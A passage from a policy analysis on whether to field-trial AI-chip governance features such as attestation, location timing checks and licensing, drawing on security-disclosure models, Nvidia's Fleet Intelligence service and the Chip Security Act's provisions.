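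However, none of this required a trial of a governance feature. University researchers studied processors that anyone could buy, and they would probably have done so whatever regulators were planning. A trial would give little extra warning about problems in parts that chip governance borrows from existing products. It could give more about new parts, such as a license check or a sealed enclosure, because outsiders cannot examine these until the maker releases some units.

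Publishing a warning about a flaw also alerts attackers. If the maker has already patched the flaw, the warning mostly endangers owners who have not updated, but attackers can keep exploiting an unrepairable flaw until the last affected chip goes out of service.

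## What attackers gain from early deployment

The argument's last premise is that the lessons from a trial outweigh the harm from exposing the feature. That harm is mostly the head start it gives attackers. Giving them an extra year matters little for a feature that has to hold throughout a long treaty, but it could matter much more for one that governments plan to use once.

Suppose every new chip contains a licensing feature that governments leave off for years and turn on only in an emergency, to stop a hostile state's chips while a crisis lasts. The feature might have to resist attack for only a few weeks, and surprise alone could be enough for that, but an early trial might remove the surprise.

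### Six kinds of exposure

How much a trial gives away depends mostly on who has the chips.

| Exposure | Trial in guarded data centers | Trial on exported chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to take apart | None, unless someone steals one | As many as the owner is willing to lose |
| Time | Time to study published documents and leaks | The whole trial, with a chip on the workbench |
| Firmware to study | Only what the maker publishes or customers can download | Every version the owner installs |
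| Exchanges with servers | What a customer who rents a chip can see | Every message, and the chance to send false ones and watch the response |
| Keys and designs reused later | Little beyond what the maker publishes | Whatever carries over to the next generation |
| A market for circumvention | None, if the feature blocks nothing | Paying customers, if the feature blocks something they want to do |

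Guards protect less if the feature is only new firmware for chips already on sale. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. A state that has some of those chips needs only a copy of the firmware, which the maker might post for public download. If the feature is a new security block or a sealed enclosure, though, guards would keep every sample from the attacker.

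If a data center rents out trial chips, a hostile state could rent one through a shell company, request attestation reports and record them. It could not open the chip or measure its power draw, and being able to do so is the main advantage of owning one.

Attackers can benefit from a short trial long after it ends if later chips reuse its keys or design. If the maker gives each chip its own key, an attacker who extracts one key can impersonate only that chip. If the same key signs the firmware for the trial and every later generation, an attacker who obtained it could compromise all of them. Weaknesses in a reused design would also carry over, because the maker can't revoke a design.

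A licensing trial that disabled smuggled chips could create a market for bypasses, like the one that grew up around Nvidia's hash-rate limiter. That market would pay people to develop skills as well as to carry out single attacks, and they would still be in business by the time anyone relied on the feature.

### Designs that survive being known

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. The best-known rule, as Petitcolas states it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. As Petitcolas notes on the website that hosts the 1883 article, the designer only has to work as if the method were public and does not have to publish it.

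Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. A defender can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when one leaks, but can't easily keep changing the design. And if the keys are random, the defender can calculate how much work it would take to guess one, which nobody can do for a design.

Attestation and licensing can follow Kerckhoffs's principle up to a point. They can use standard, public signature methods, so a trial would give nothing away by showing how the signatures work. But Kerckhoffs assumed that an enemy might capture the equipment without the key, whereas the owner of an exported chip also has the key, locked inside the chip. Security therefore also depends on how well the hardware hides the key, which can't be expressed as the number of guesses an attacker would need. Anderson, in *Security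 in Open versus Closed Systems*, warns that people can often reverse engineer even devices designed to be tamper-proof, with surprisingly little effort.

A trial on exported chips would let attackers practice on this weak point. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that the loss is small for a treaty feature, because a design that is safe only while nobody knows where its tamper sensors are would fail soon after people began relying on it anyway. This reasoning applies less well to the emergency feature, because if it has to work only once, a few weeks of secrecy is enough.

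### When openness helps both sides equally

Anderson modeled whether making flaws easier to find helps attackers or defenders more. The model builds on the reasoning behind Bishop and Bloomfield's reliability limit, in which rarer flaws are more likely to stay hidden through t hours of random testing. In a system with many flaws, the rate at which further testing finds one falls roughly as K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code.

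Suppose the maker hides the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the maker's testers also have to work without the code, their t hours are worth only t/λ, so they leave more flaws behind. An attacker with the code would find those flaws at a rate of λK/t, but an attacker without it is λ times slower, so the rate is K/t, the same as if the maker hadn't hidden the code.

The maker gains if its testers can see everything and attackers can't, because the attackers' rate then falls to K/(λt). Anderson expects this advantage to fade in large commercial products, where tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more testing than the staff. A chip governance feature would have few outside testers, so its maker could keep the advantage much longer.

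The same formula can give a rough estimate of a trial's effect. Suppose K is 10 and the maker's side has already searched for 100,000 hours. A new attacker would then find a circumvention path about once every 10,000 hours. A trial with invited testers adds 50,000 hours of searching and repair, which lowers the rate to once every 15,000 hours. If the trial uses exported chips, it also gives a hostile state an extra 10,000 hours to search. The table shows the chance that the state has at least one working path when it needs one.

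| Hours the state would have without a trial | No trial | Guarded trial | Trial on exported chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (a treaty that has run for years) | 86% | 74% | 86% |
| 500 (a feature nobody has seen, used once) | 5% | 3% | 50% |

A trial helps if it increases the maker's searching by a larger proportion than the state's. In the treaty case, the exported trial increases both by half, so the effects cancel out. In the emergency case, the state starts with almost no searching, so even a modest head start increases its total by a large proportion. A guarded trial improves the odds in both cases because it adds only to the maker's searching.

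The 500-hour figure favors the defender. A state that assigned 500 engineers to the problem would reach that total in an hour, though extra staff can't always speed up laboratory work on hardware. If the state could put in 20,000 hours during the first week of the crisis, the emergency row would look like the treaty row.

Anderson's result also depends on the system having enough flaws for statistics to apply and on testers searching at random. A small permit check may have two flaws or none. Real testers search the parts that suit their skills and equipment, so a determined government could examine one neglected component far more closely than any volunteer would.

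Attackers have the advantage when a system has many flaws that are each hard to find. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker who needs only one will find it after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is about one in a thousand. A trial could do little to secure a feature with so many rare flaws, however many testers took part.

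Anderson also describes vendors who keep quiet about flaws until they are forced to act. One spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. The table is based on the assumption that the maker repairs what the testers find, and a maker like that one would accept the exposure and gain little.

### The advantage of a first use

Military planners think secrecy protects them, while many software engineers think it mostly hides bad designs. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains the disagreement by comparing how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

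| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Whether secrecy works depends largely on whether the attack is the first. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft by the law professor Peter Swire, illustrates this with a pit covered by leaves. The pit catches a trespasser who doesn't know about it, but it stops working if trespassers can come back, learn from each attempt and warn their friends. Attackers of firewalls and mass-market programs can do all three, so hiding how these systems work achieves little.

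The emergency feature would surprise chip owners the first time it was used, and after that they would study what had stopped their chips. But a government that follows the news knows that American lawmakers want security features in exported chips, so it would already be looking for hidden ones.

Swire illustrates how many samples an attacker needs with a program that has traps on eleven of its twelve ways in. Each trap freezes the program for good. A hacker with one copy has a 1 in 12 chance of choosing the safe way. With six copies the chance is one half, and with twelve the hacker is sure to succeed. A chip that erases its keys when someone opens it works in much the same way. Going from no samples to a dozen therefore helps an attacker much more than going from 1,000 to 100,000. The owner of a few thousand exported chips could probably sacrifice a dozen and report them as ordinary hardware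 failures.

Dave Aitel, a critic on a security mailing list, objected that an attacker never needs more than one copy of a program, because anyone can run it as often as they like. Swire replied that attackers can't do this when the software runs on someone else's system and they lack continuous access (Aitel 2004, in *Security & Obscurity*). Those conditions fairly describe a trial in a guarded data center. The objection is also weaker for hardware, because nobody can restore a chip from a backup after it has destroyed its key.

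Defenders can change a trap after attackers have learned about it. In Swire's example, the owner fills in some pits between attacks and digs others, so a map from the last attack is useless. After a trial, the maker of a chip feature could similarly use a signed update to change the alarm thresholds or the timing of the checks, but it could not move a tamper sensor in a chip already sold.

Swire also compares the pit with a hidden camera. Someone who falls into a pit learns where it is, but someone filmed by a hidden camera learns nothing unless the camera's owner publishes the pictures. Log-only operation is like the camera because a chip owner who sends a false report gets no sign that the server caught it. If the feature blocks the chip instead, the owner knows at once that the attempt failed. Log-only operation therefore reveals much less to attackers, but it is a poor way to learn how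 owners react to a refusal.

It is hard to know how much attackers learn. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thinks this is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and warns that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often difficult. The 10,000-hour figure in the example above could also be too low. If the true figure for the exported trial were 30,000, the state's chance in the treaty case would rise from 86% to 96%, and the trial would have done harm.

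### A quiet period after release

Software usually has a quiet period just after release, before anyone reports a flaw that attackers could use. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured this period for 700 releases of 38 popular programs, using more than 30,000 vulnerabilities that became public between 1999 and early 2008. The median time from release to the first public vulnerability was 110 days.

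Ordinary bugs turn up fastest right after release, but vulnerabilities turned up more slowly at first. In 62% of the releases, the time from release to the first vulnerability was longer than the time from the first to the second. The median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54, and for major releases it was 1.8.

Clark and colleagues think there is a quiet period before the first flaw is found in a new release because attackers need time to become familiar with the system. Of these first flaws, 77% also affected older versions, where someone would have found them earlier if they had been easy to find. The quiet period was shorter when the first flaw was in old code than when it was in new code. In about a fifth of cases the first flaw was already public at release, and including these cases reduces the median quiet period to 83 days.

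For a feature that has to work for a few weeks in a crisis, 110 days without a new public flaw might be enough, but a trial on exported chips could use up that time. A 90-day trial would be a particularly poor choice, because the maker would probably learn of no new flaws while attackers became familiar with the feature. Fewer than half of the releases had a public flaw within 90 days, not counting flaws already public at release.

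The quiet period probably doesn't end because time passes, though. If it ends because attackers become familiar with the feature, a trial in which no attacker touches the feature leaves most of the period intact. A feature built on existing code may have little quiet period to begin with. Researchers have studied attestation on current chips for years, so a licensing feature that relied on it would start with a weakness that attackers already know how to look for. A treaty feature that has to hold for a decade gains almost nothing from a quiet period of 110 days.

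The pattern may extend beyond programs. In what they call a cursory first analysis, Clark, Blaze and Smith (*Blood in the Water*) found similar quiet periods in a well-known key exchange protocol, in hash functions (which produce short fingerprints of data) and in virtual machine software. The protocol went a long time without attacks, then had a burst of them. If a chip feature followed the same pattern, a trial that ended shortly before the burst would miss those attacks.

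All these figures are measured from the day a flaw became public, and a state that finds a flaw has no reason to announce it. Dumitraș, a researcher at the University of Maryland, describes 18 secret attacks that lasted a median of at least eight months. Attacks may therefore be under way when none have been reported, so a lack of reported attacks is a poor reason to expect an untried feature to work.

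Organizers can also end the quiet period by publishing a trial's findings. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that announcing flaws publicly, rather than reporting them privately first, made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. According to the researchers' summary on an LSE blog, the total number of attacks, measured from 2.4 billion alerts at 960 firms, was about the same either way, but attacks on publicly announced flaws started and ended sooner. This is mildly good news for a trial, since attacks that end before anyone relies on the features do less harm, but it would be bad news if a crisis came a month after publication.

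### The cost in trust

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia sells in China (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, Associated Press). The phrase refers to hidden ways to track the chips or turn them off remotely. The US government had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier, and Nvidia denied that its chips have any such backdoor (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

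The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It did not point to anything it had found in a chip. China Daily's *China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator also told Nvidia to submit proof. On August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work.

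The authorities may have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chipmakers. Still, the episode suggests that much of the loss of trust occurs before any trial, since talk of a feature was enough to start it. A trial could add to the loss by showing that the feature works, which would give a foreign regulator better evidence than an expert's remark. The loss of trust also affects every chip the company sells abroad, not just the few thousand in the trial.

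Nvidia argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", create a single point of failure and damage trust in American technology. It cites the Clipper chip as a warning. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, but regards a control wired into the chip as a permanent flaw.

A single point of failure is a serious risk for licensing. Whoever stole the issuer's signing key or took over its servers might be able to stop chips all over the world. An attacker could then harm honest owners, which is worse than getting around the feature. A trial avoids this risk only if the trial version has no blocking code, because an attacker could try to switch on code that is present but disabled.

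The argument is much weaker against location verification. CAIS Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act rules out kill switches and that a timing check would need only a software update. The check would use the channel that attestation already uses, and could neither slow a chip nor see what it was computing. The group also uses Nvidia's own distinction against the company, because the owner would control this software. But the owner could then remove it, so the check works only if someone treats a chip that doesn't respond as suspicious.

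Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that location features could be spoofed and would create a map of sensitive sites. The worry about spoofing is overstated for timing checks, since a proxy can only make a chip look farther away. A cheater would have to copy the chip's key or hide the real chip behind a legitimate one nearby. The map would be a real risk to customers, but in a trial with a few volunteer data centers it would include only a few sites, many of them already public.

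Supporters also complain of a "Catch-22". The CAIS Action Fund says trade associations oppose deploying location verification but also want it "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. A small trial would not meet that standard, but it would replace some of the guesses on both sides with measurements.

How much a trial damages trust depends partly on how openly the maker runs it. Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service is a possible model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that customers choose whether to install it, that its code is open for anyone to audit and that it cannot shut down a chip. A trial on the same terms would give foreign buyers little new reason for suspicion. It would also give attackers the code, but under Kerckhoffs's principle that should do very little harm to a well-designed feature.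 A secret trial would protect the code but, if discovered, would confirm what the Chinese regulator had alleged.

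## What is running now and what it can teach

Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is already a large deployment, not just a possible model for a trial. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that the service covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that some customers will have to use it. The service includes attestation and a form of location reporting. Licensing and metering have no comparable deployment on AI chips.

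### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia previewed the service in December 2025 as optional software that customers would install themselves. It released the finished version for free in May 2026, after feedback from early customers such as the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on the GPU server. According to Nvidia, the agent sends readings of power, temperature, utilization, memory traffic and hardware errors to a cloud service, which looks for signs of trouble and shows the customer the state of its whole fleet. The agent can read a server's settings but cannot change them.

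Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent also runs an attestation check through Nvidia's verifier, which returns pass or fail. A failed check doesn't block anything, so the service is a form of log-only operation.

Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of the H100, a Hopper chip, therefore get monitoring without attestation, although the chip can produce signed reports. If Petrie and Aarne are right about how slowly new chips replace old ones, many chips in use will lack Fleet Intelligence's attestation for years.

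Both the customer and Nvidia see the data. The agent's code is open, but the agent sends its readings to Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia uses anonymous fault data from the whole fleet to better predict hardware failures. US officials are involved through audits. Nvidia describes the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

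It is less clear how the service establishes a chip's location. In May, Nvidia described "compute zones", groups of servers that the customer has enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. If the location comes only from enrollment, an owner could enroll a server as being in Malaysia and run it in China. Nvidia may also use network addresses or timing, but its announcements mention neither. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

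### From voluntary service to reliance

The November requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date.

Until then, Fleet Intelligence was close to a trial, since no rule or export decision was known to depend on it. That could change quickly. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells GPU servers and has a hub in Malaysia. He said the company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Any approval given on those terms would rely on the tool.

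Faults that used to be harmless could then hurt an honest neocloud. In June, a server that failed its check because the verifier's list lacked its firmware version would have produced a red mark on a dashboard. During a BIS audit, the same failure could look like tampering.

Nvidia should have a good record of how often such failures happen. If most of the 100,000 GPUs support attestation, the service runs nearly as many checks a day as the regulator in the earlier false-alarm example, and Nvidia could replace that example's guessed error rate with a measured one. But Nvidia has not announced how many of the GPUs support attestation, how many checks fail or why, or how many data centers the GPUs are in. For faults that affect a whole site at once, the number of data centers matters more than the number of chips.

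The service covers only part of the problem it is now meant to help solve. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number that Fleet Intelligence monitors. Smugglers are unlikely to install the agent, and a rule for neoclouds would not cover a buyer that poses as an ordinary company.

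### Timing checks on the H100

Developers have demonstrated location verification by timing on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Dorsey says the method can place a chip in the right country without hardware changes, but does not name the developers or give error rates. The CAIS Action Fund also says that working prototypes exist on H100s. Both Dorsey and the Fund support a tracking law.

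The demonstrations are good evidence that the chip's existing security hardware can answer a timed challenge. They are weaker evidence of how this would work in a busy cluster, where the time a chip takes to sign its reply could vary with its workload and firmware. Each extra millisecond of total delay adds 150 kilometers to the chip's maximum possible distance from the verifier. If signing takes 5 milliseconds and the verifier makes no allowance for it, that maximum rises by 750 kilometers.

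The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an owner who sped up signing could then make the chip look closer than it is. If the verifier subtracts 5 milliseconds and the chip signs in 3, the chip could look up to 300 kilometers closer, which could put it on the wrong side of a border. The common claim that cheaters can only make a chip look farther away therefore holds only if the verifier never subtracts more than the fastest possible signing time. Field measurements on several firmware versions would show the fastest time for honest users, but finding out how far an owner could shorten it would require inviting someone to attack the chip.

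There is at least one older case of a company tracking its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report, based on two sources, that Alphabet uses something similar to track its in-house Tensor chips across its data centers to protect against theft. Alphabet probably knows a lot about how such tracking fails in ordinary use. But it both owns the chips and does the checking, so its experience wouldn't show how an unwilling owner behaves.

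### What CSET's simulations add

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most detailed comparison of ways to locate chips. It comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner in an interview.

The team reviewed five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network mapping and timed replies. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

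With its dashboards and fleet reports, Fleet Intelligence looks most like an inventory management tool, a type of tool CSET found not secure enough. Its attestation check might improve that verdict for newer chips, but a signed report proves only which chip sent it and doesn't establish the chip's location.

The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips inspections and timed replies would each detect per dollar. Inspections did not detect more than timed replies in any scenario. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious chips.

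Varying the inputs shows that the ranking doesn't depend on any one value of them, but running more scenarios can't correct an assumption that all of them share. If every scenario underestimated how often a healthy chip fails to reply, for example, running ten million of them would not reveal the mistake, much as ten thousand identical chips don't reveal a fault triggered by a date.

Feldgoise also says that timed replies have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter. Even the amount of smuggling is uncertain, because investigators don't detect every case. If known cases involved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling goes undetected, and one million if 90% does. Wide deployment of location verification would help narrow that range by showing how many exported chips never reply.

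### Licensing and metering

Licensing is the least field-tested of the four features. The nearest commercial case is still Intel On Demand, which Ansari cites. Its customers buy licenses for certain processor functions, but the processor still works without them. The issuer of a governance license could refuse to grant it, and a refusal could make the whole chip unusable, so owners would have far more reason to resist.

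Lawmakers may require chip licensing before it has had much field testing. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told MIT Technology Review that he planned to introduce a bill in the new year requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs. The system would verify a license before a chip could connect. Reuters had reported an earlier plan by Foster to stop chips from booting if they were not licensed under export controls.

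Metering exists only as ordinary telemetry. Fleet Intelligence reports how busy each GPU is, but the owner can alter these reports, and metering requires a record that the owner can't alter. The agent runs on the owner's server, and Nvidia describes the telemetry as "customer managed and customizable". Nvidia says that the GPU signs its attestation measurements, but doesn't say that it signs the usage figures.

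Even accurate telemetry would be a poor substitute for a count of operations, because utilization usually means the share of time in which a chip had any work running, no matter how hard it was working. Suppose that 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, report 90% utilization for 30 days. If they ran at full speed during those hours, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but at 30% of full speed they would perform only about 0.7 × 10²⁵. A regulator could not tell from the reported utilization whether the chips had crossed the threshold.

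A limited trial could compare such estimates with the operation counts that developers record for their own training runs. That would show how accurate telemetry is when nobody is cheating, but not whether a protected meter works, since nobody has deployed one.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would do this in stages. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed a full version of the act for the House defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Most of the duties in that version would fall on the Secretary of Commerce.

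| Time after the law takes effect | What the Commerce Department does |
|---|---|
| At once | Starts an assessment of possible security mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose, with a roadmap |
| 270 days | Proposes regulations |
| 1 year | Issues a final rule and requires a mechanism on covered chips that are exported |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more years | Reviews the mechanisms and reports on possible improvements |
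| Up to 2 years after a review | May require improved mechanisms on newly exported chips |

The schedule requires the department to consult companies, security experts and the public before the rule takes effect, but it doesn't require a field trial in a data center. The yearly reviews begin a year after the requirement, so officials would mostly learn from a system they already rely on.

Some provisions would nevertheless make a trial easier. The department may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could start with a few cooperative operators. The first requirement can use only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. This favors software that already runs on many chips, and it gives companies a reason to have a technique working in the field before then.

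The law would not necessarily produce any experience with chip features. The Huizenga text accepts several kinds of mechanism:

- on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic assurances from a US-based or otherwise trusted company that all its chips are accounted for;
- timed replies to trusted servers;
- other methods that the department finds convincing.

The bill uses "attestations" to mean assurances made by people at the company, not a chip's signed report. If the department let most exporters choose audits and assurances, the law could be in force for years without anyone learning how well timing checks work.

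Nothing in the text directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a feature that restricts where a chip will work, or a location check that needs new hardware. This is weaker than a ban, because the department might still be able to require them under its other export powers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process, and noted that the draft put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

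### Reports of tampering and what it costs

Two parts of the bill could produce evidence about circumvention that is hard to get any other way. One would require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, including when there was evidence of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to repair the mechanism, which should filter out many ordinary breakdowns.

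The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March version made this reporting mandatory, according to the passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Under Huizenga's June version, the final rule "may" include it. Without the reports, the yearly reviews would have much less information to draw on. Even with them, BIS would hear only about tampering that somebody noticed, so a year with few reports would be weak evidence that little tampering had occurred.

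The other part is an estimate, in each yearly review, of what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale. Scale matters because a smuggler has to develop a bypass only once. Suppose developing it costs $5 million and applying it costs another $100 per chip. The total would be about $2,200 per chip for the smuggler with 2,400 chips in the CNAS case, but $125 per chip for a network that moved 200,000. A mechanism could therefore make smuggling unprofitable for small operations while barely hindering a state.

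The department would have to send these reviews to Congress in unclassified form, though it could put sensitive parts in a classified annex. A public estimate that a certain check costs $125 a chip to defeat would interest both smugglers and lawmakers. The department would also have to consider whether each mechanism could introduce new vulnerabilities into the chips.

Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, objects to the slow pace and wants the department to move well ahead of its deadlines. An early version of the bill, from May 2025, gave the department 180 days to require a mechanism, and the March version gives it a year. Improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the law takes effect. But for a feature that has never run in the field, the extra six months could be useful if the department used them for a trial.

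### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants it in the annual defense bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Sen. Jim Banks's office, reported that the Senate's package of agreed changes to its defense bill would include the chip bill. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defense bill 219–206 on July 22, while the Senate's was stalled.

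*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the final defense package. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to include them. As of December 4, negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Its deadlines and reporting rules could still differ from those in Huizenga's version.

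Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. If it included Huizenga's deadlines and the president signed it on December 31, 2026, the first report would be due on July 29, 2027, and the requirement by the end of that year.

### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The industry's main public objection is that none of this has been tried. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

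Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. Newsroom America reports that, in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives told Foster the company could implement the measures. Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account.

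Foster has an interest in making the bill look easy to carry out, but other evidence supports his account. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Less than three weeks after Foster's account appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require a tool for verifying location.

Calling software checks infeasible is therefore hard to defend. A better objection is that they are untested. Nvidia's private assurance doesn't answer this objection, because a company can be sure it can build something without knowing how it will behave in other people's data centers. The objection is weakening for attestation, which Fleet Intelligence checks daily on newer Nvidia chips. It still holds for timed replies from thousands of chips, especially when the chips' owners want to cheat.

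This objection is of limited help to the trade associations because it is also the best argument for starting a trial now. They could ask for a trial before the rule takes effect, and their members own the chips and data centers it would need.

### Which premises these deployments can test

| Deployment | Unknown faults | Repair before reliance | Cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence with volunteers | Good test of everyday faults in attestation | Good test for software and firmware | Hardly tests it |
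| Fleet Intelligence as a requirement for neoclouds | Also tests how unwilling owners react | Poor test, since reliance may start at once | Tests it a little |
| Timing checks on H100s | Tests only whether the method works | Doesn't test it | Doesn't test it |
| Chip Security Act, if it becomes law | Depends on which mechanisms companies use | Tests repairs after reliance has begun | Could produce estimates of what tampering costs |

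Fleet Intelligence is most useful for testing the premises about finding and repairing faults. Besides the rate of false alarms, its daily checks can measure how long operators take to install new firmware, which a regulator needs to know to set a grace period. Nvidia could work this out from the results it already receives and publish it without naming customers.

The service is a much weaker test of circumvention, because operators who installed a free monitoring tool for their own benefit had no reason to deceive it. The requirement for neoclouds will bring in some owners who would rather not use the service, and possibly a few with something to hide. They would be the first users with a real motive to attack the system, and they would arrive at about the time officials start using its results.

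They would also get feedback that a regulator's system should not give them. Fleet Intelligence shows customers the result of each attestation check and lets them run one whenever they like. This helps an honest operator fix problems quickly, but a dishonest one could try a forged report, see whether it passed, change it and try again. Because the operator learns the result every time, the service lacks one of the main protections of log-only operation. Nvidia could keep the dashboard and still run separate checks whose results only it sees.

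A chip that stops reporting may be a better sign of trouble than one that fails a check. An owner who sold 500 GPUs to a smuggler would not need to forge anything if nobody noticed that 500 agents had stopped reporting. Noticing requires a list of the chips each company should have. Feldgoise points out that an AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, so the chip's designer may not have such a list. Huizenga's version of the Act lets the Commerce Department keep one, with each chip's location and current user, but does not require it to. Rehman thinks the list should be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty.

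## Weighing a trial and setting its terms

Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act are each relevant to some of the four premises, but the decision to hold a trial depends on all four. A simple model can combine them. The model is only an illustration and its inputs are guesses, but it shows that much more exposure is acceptable in a trial when repairs are good than when they are poor.

### A model of the four premises

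The model has four variables:

- q is the chance that the feature has a hidden fault that would defeat it at reliance.
- d is the chance that a trial finds that fault.
- r is the chance that the maker repairs the fault in time, once the trial has found it.
- x is the added chance that exposure lets attackers win against a feature that would otherwise have held.

Without a trial, the feature holds with probability 1 − q. A trial adds the cases in which it finds the fault and the maker repairs it, which have probability qdr. Exposure then takes away a share x of all the good cases, so the feature holds with probability

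(1 − q + qdr)(1 − x)

Suppose q is 0.5, d is 0.4 and x is 0.1. If the maker repairs 70% of what the trial finds, the feature's chance of holding rises from 50% to 57.6%. If the maker repairs only 10%, the chance falls to 46.8% and the trial has done harm. The trial raises the chance of holding as long as

x < qdr / (1 − q + qdr)

This limit is about 0.22 when r is 0.7 and about 0.04 when r is 0.1. If x is 0.1, r has to exceed about 0.28. The table varies the other inputs one at a time.

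| Case | q | d | r | Holds without a trial | Holds with a trial, x = 0.1 | Largest x at which the trial pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good repairs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 50% | 57.6% | 22% |
| Poor repairs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% | 46.8% | 4% |
| Feature probably sound | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 80% | 77.0% | 7% |
| Feature probably faulty | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 20% | 38.2% | 53% |
| Trial rarely finds the fault | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 50% | 46.6% | 3% |
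| Trial often finds the fault | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 50% | 63.9% | 30% |

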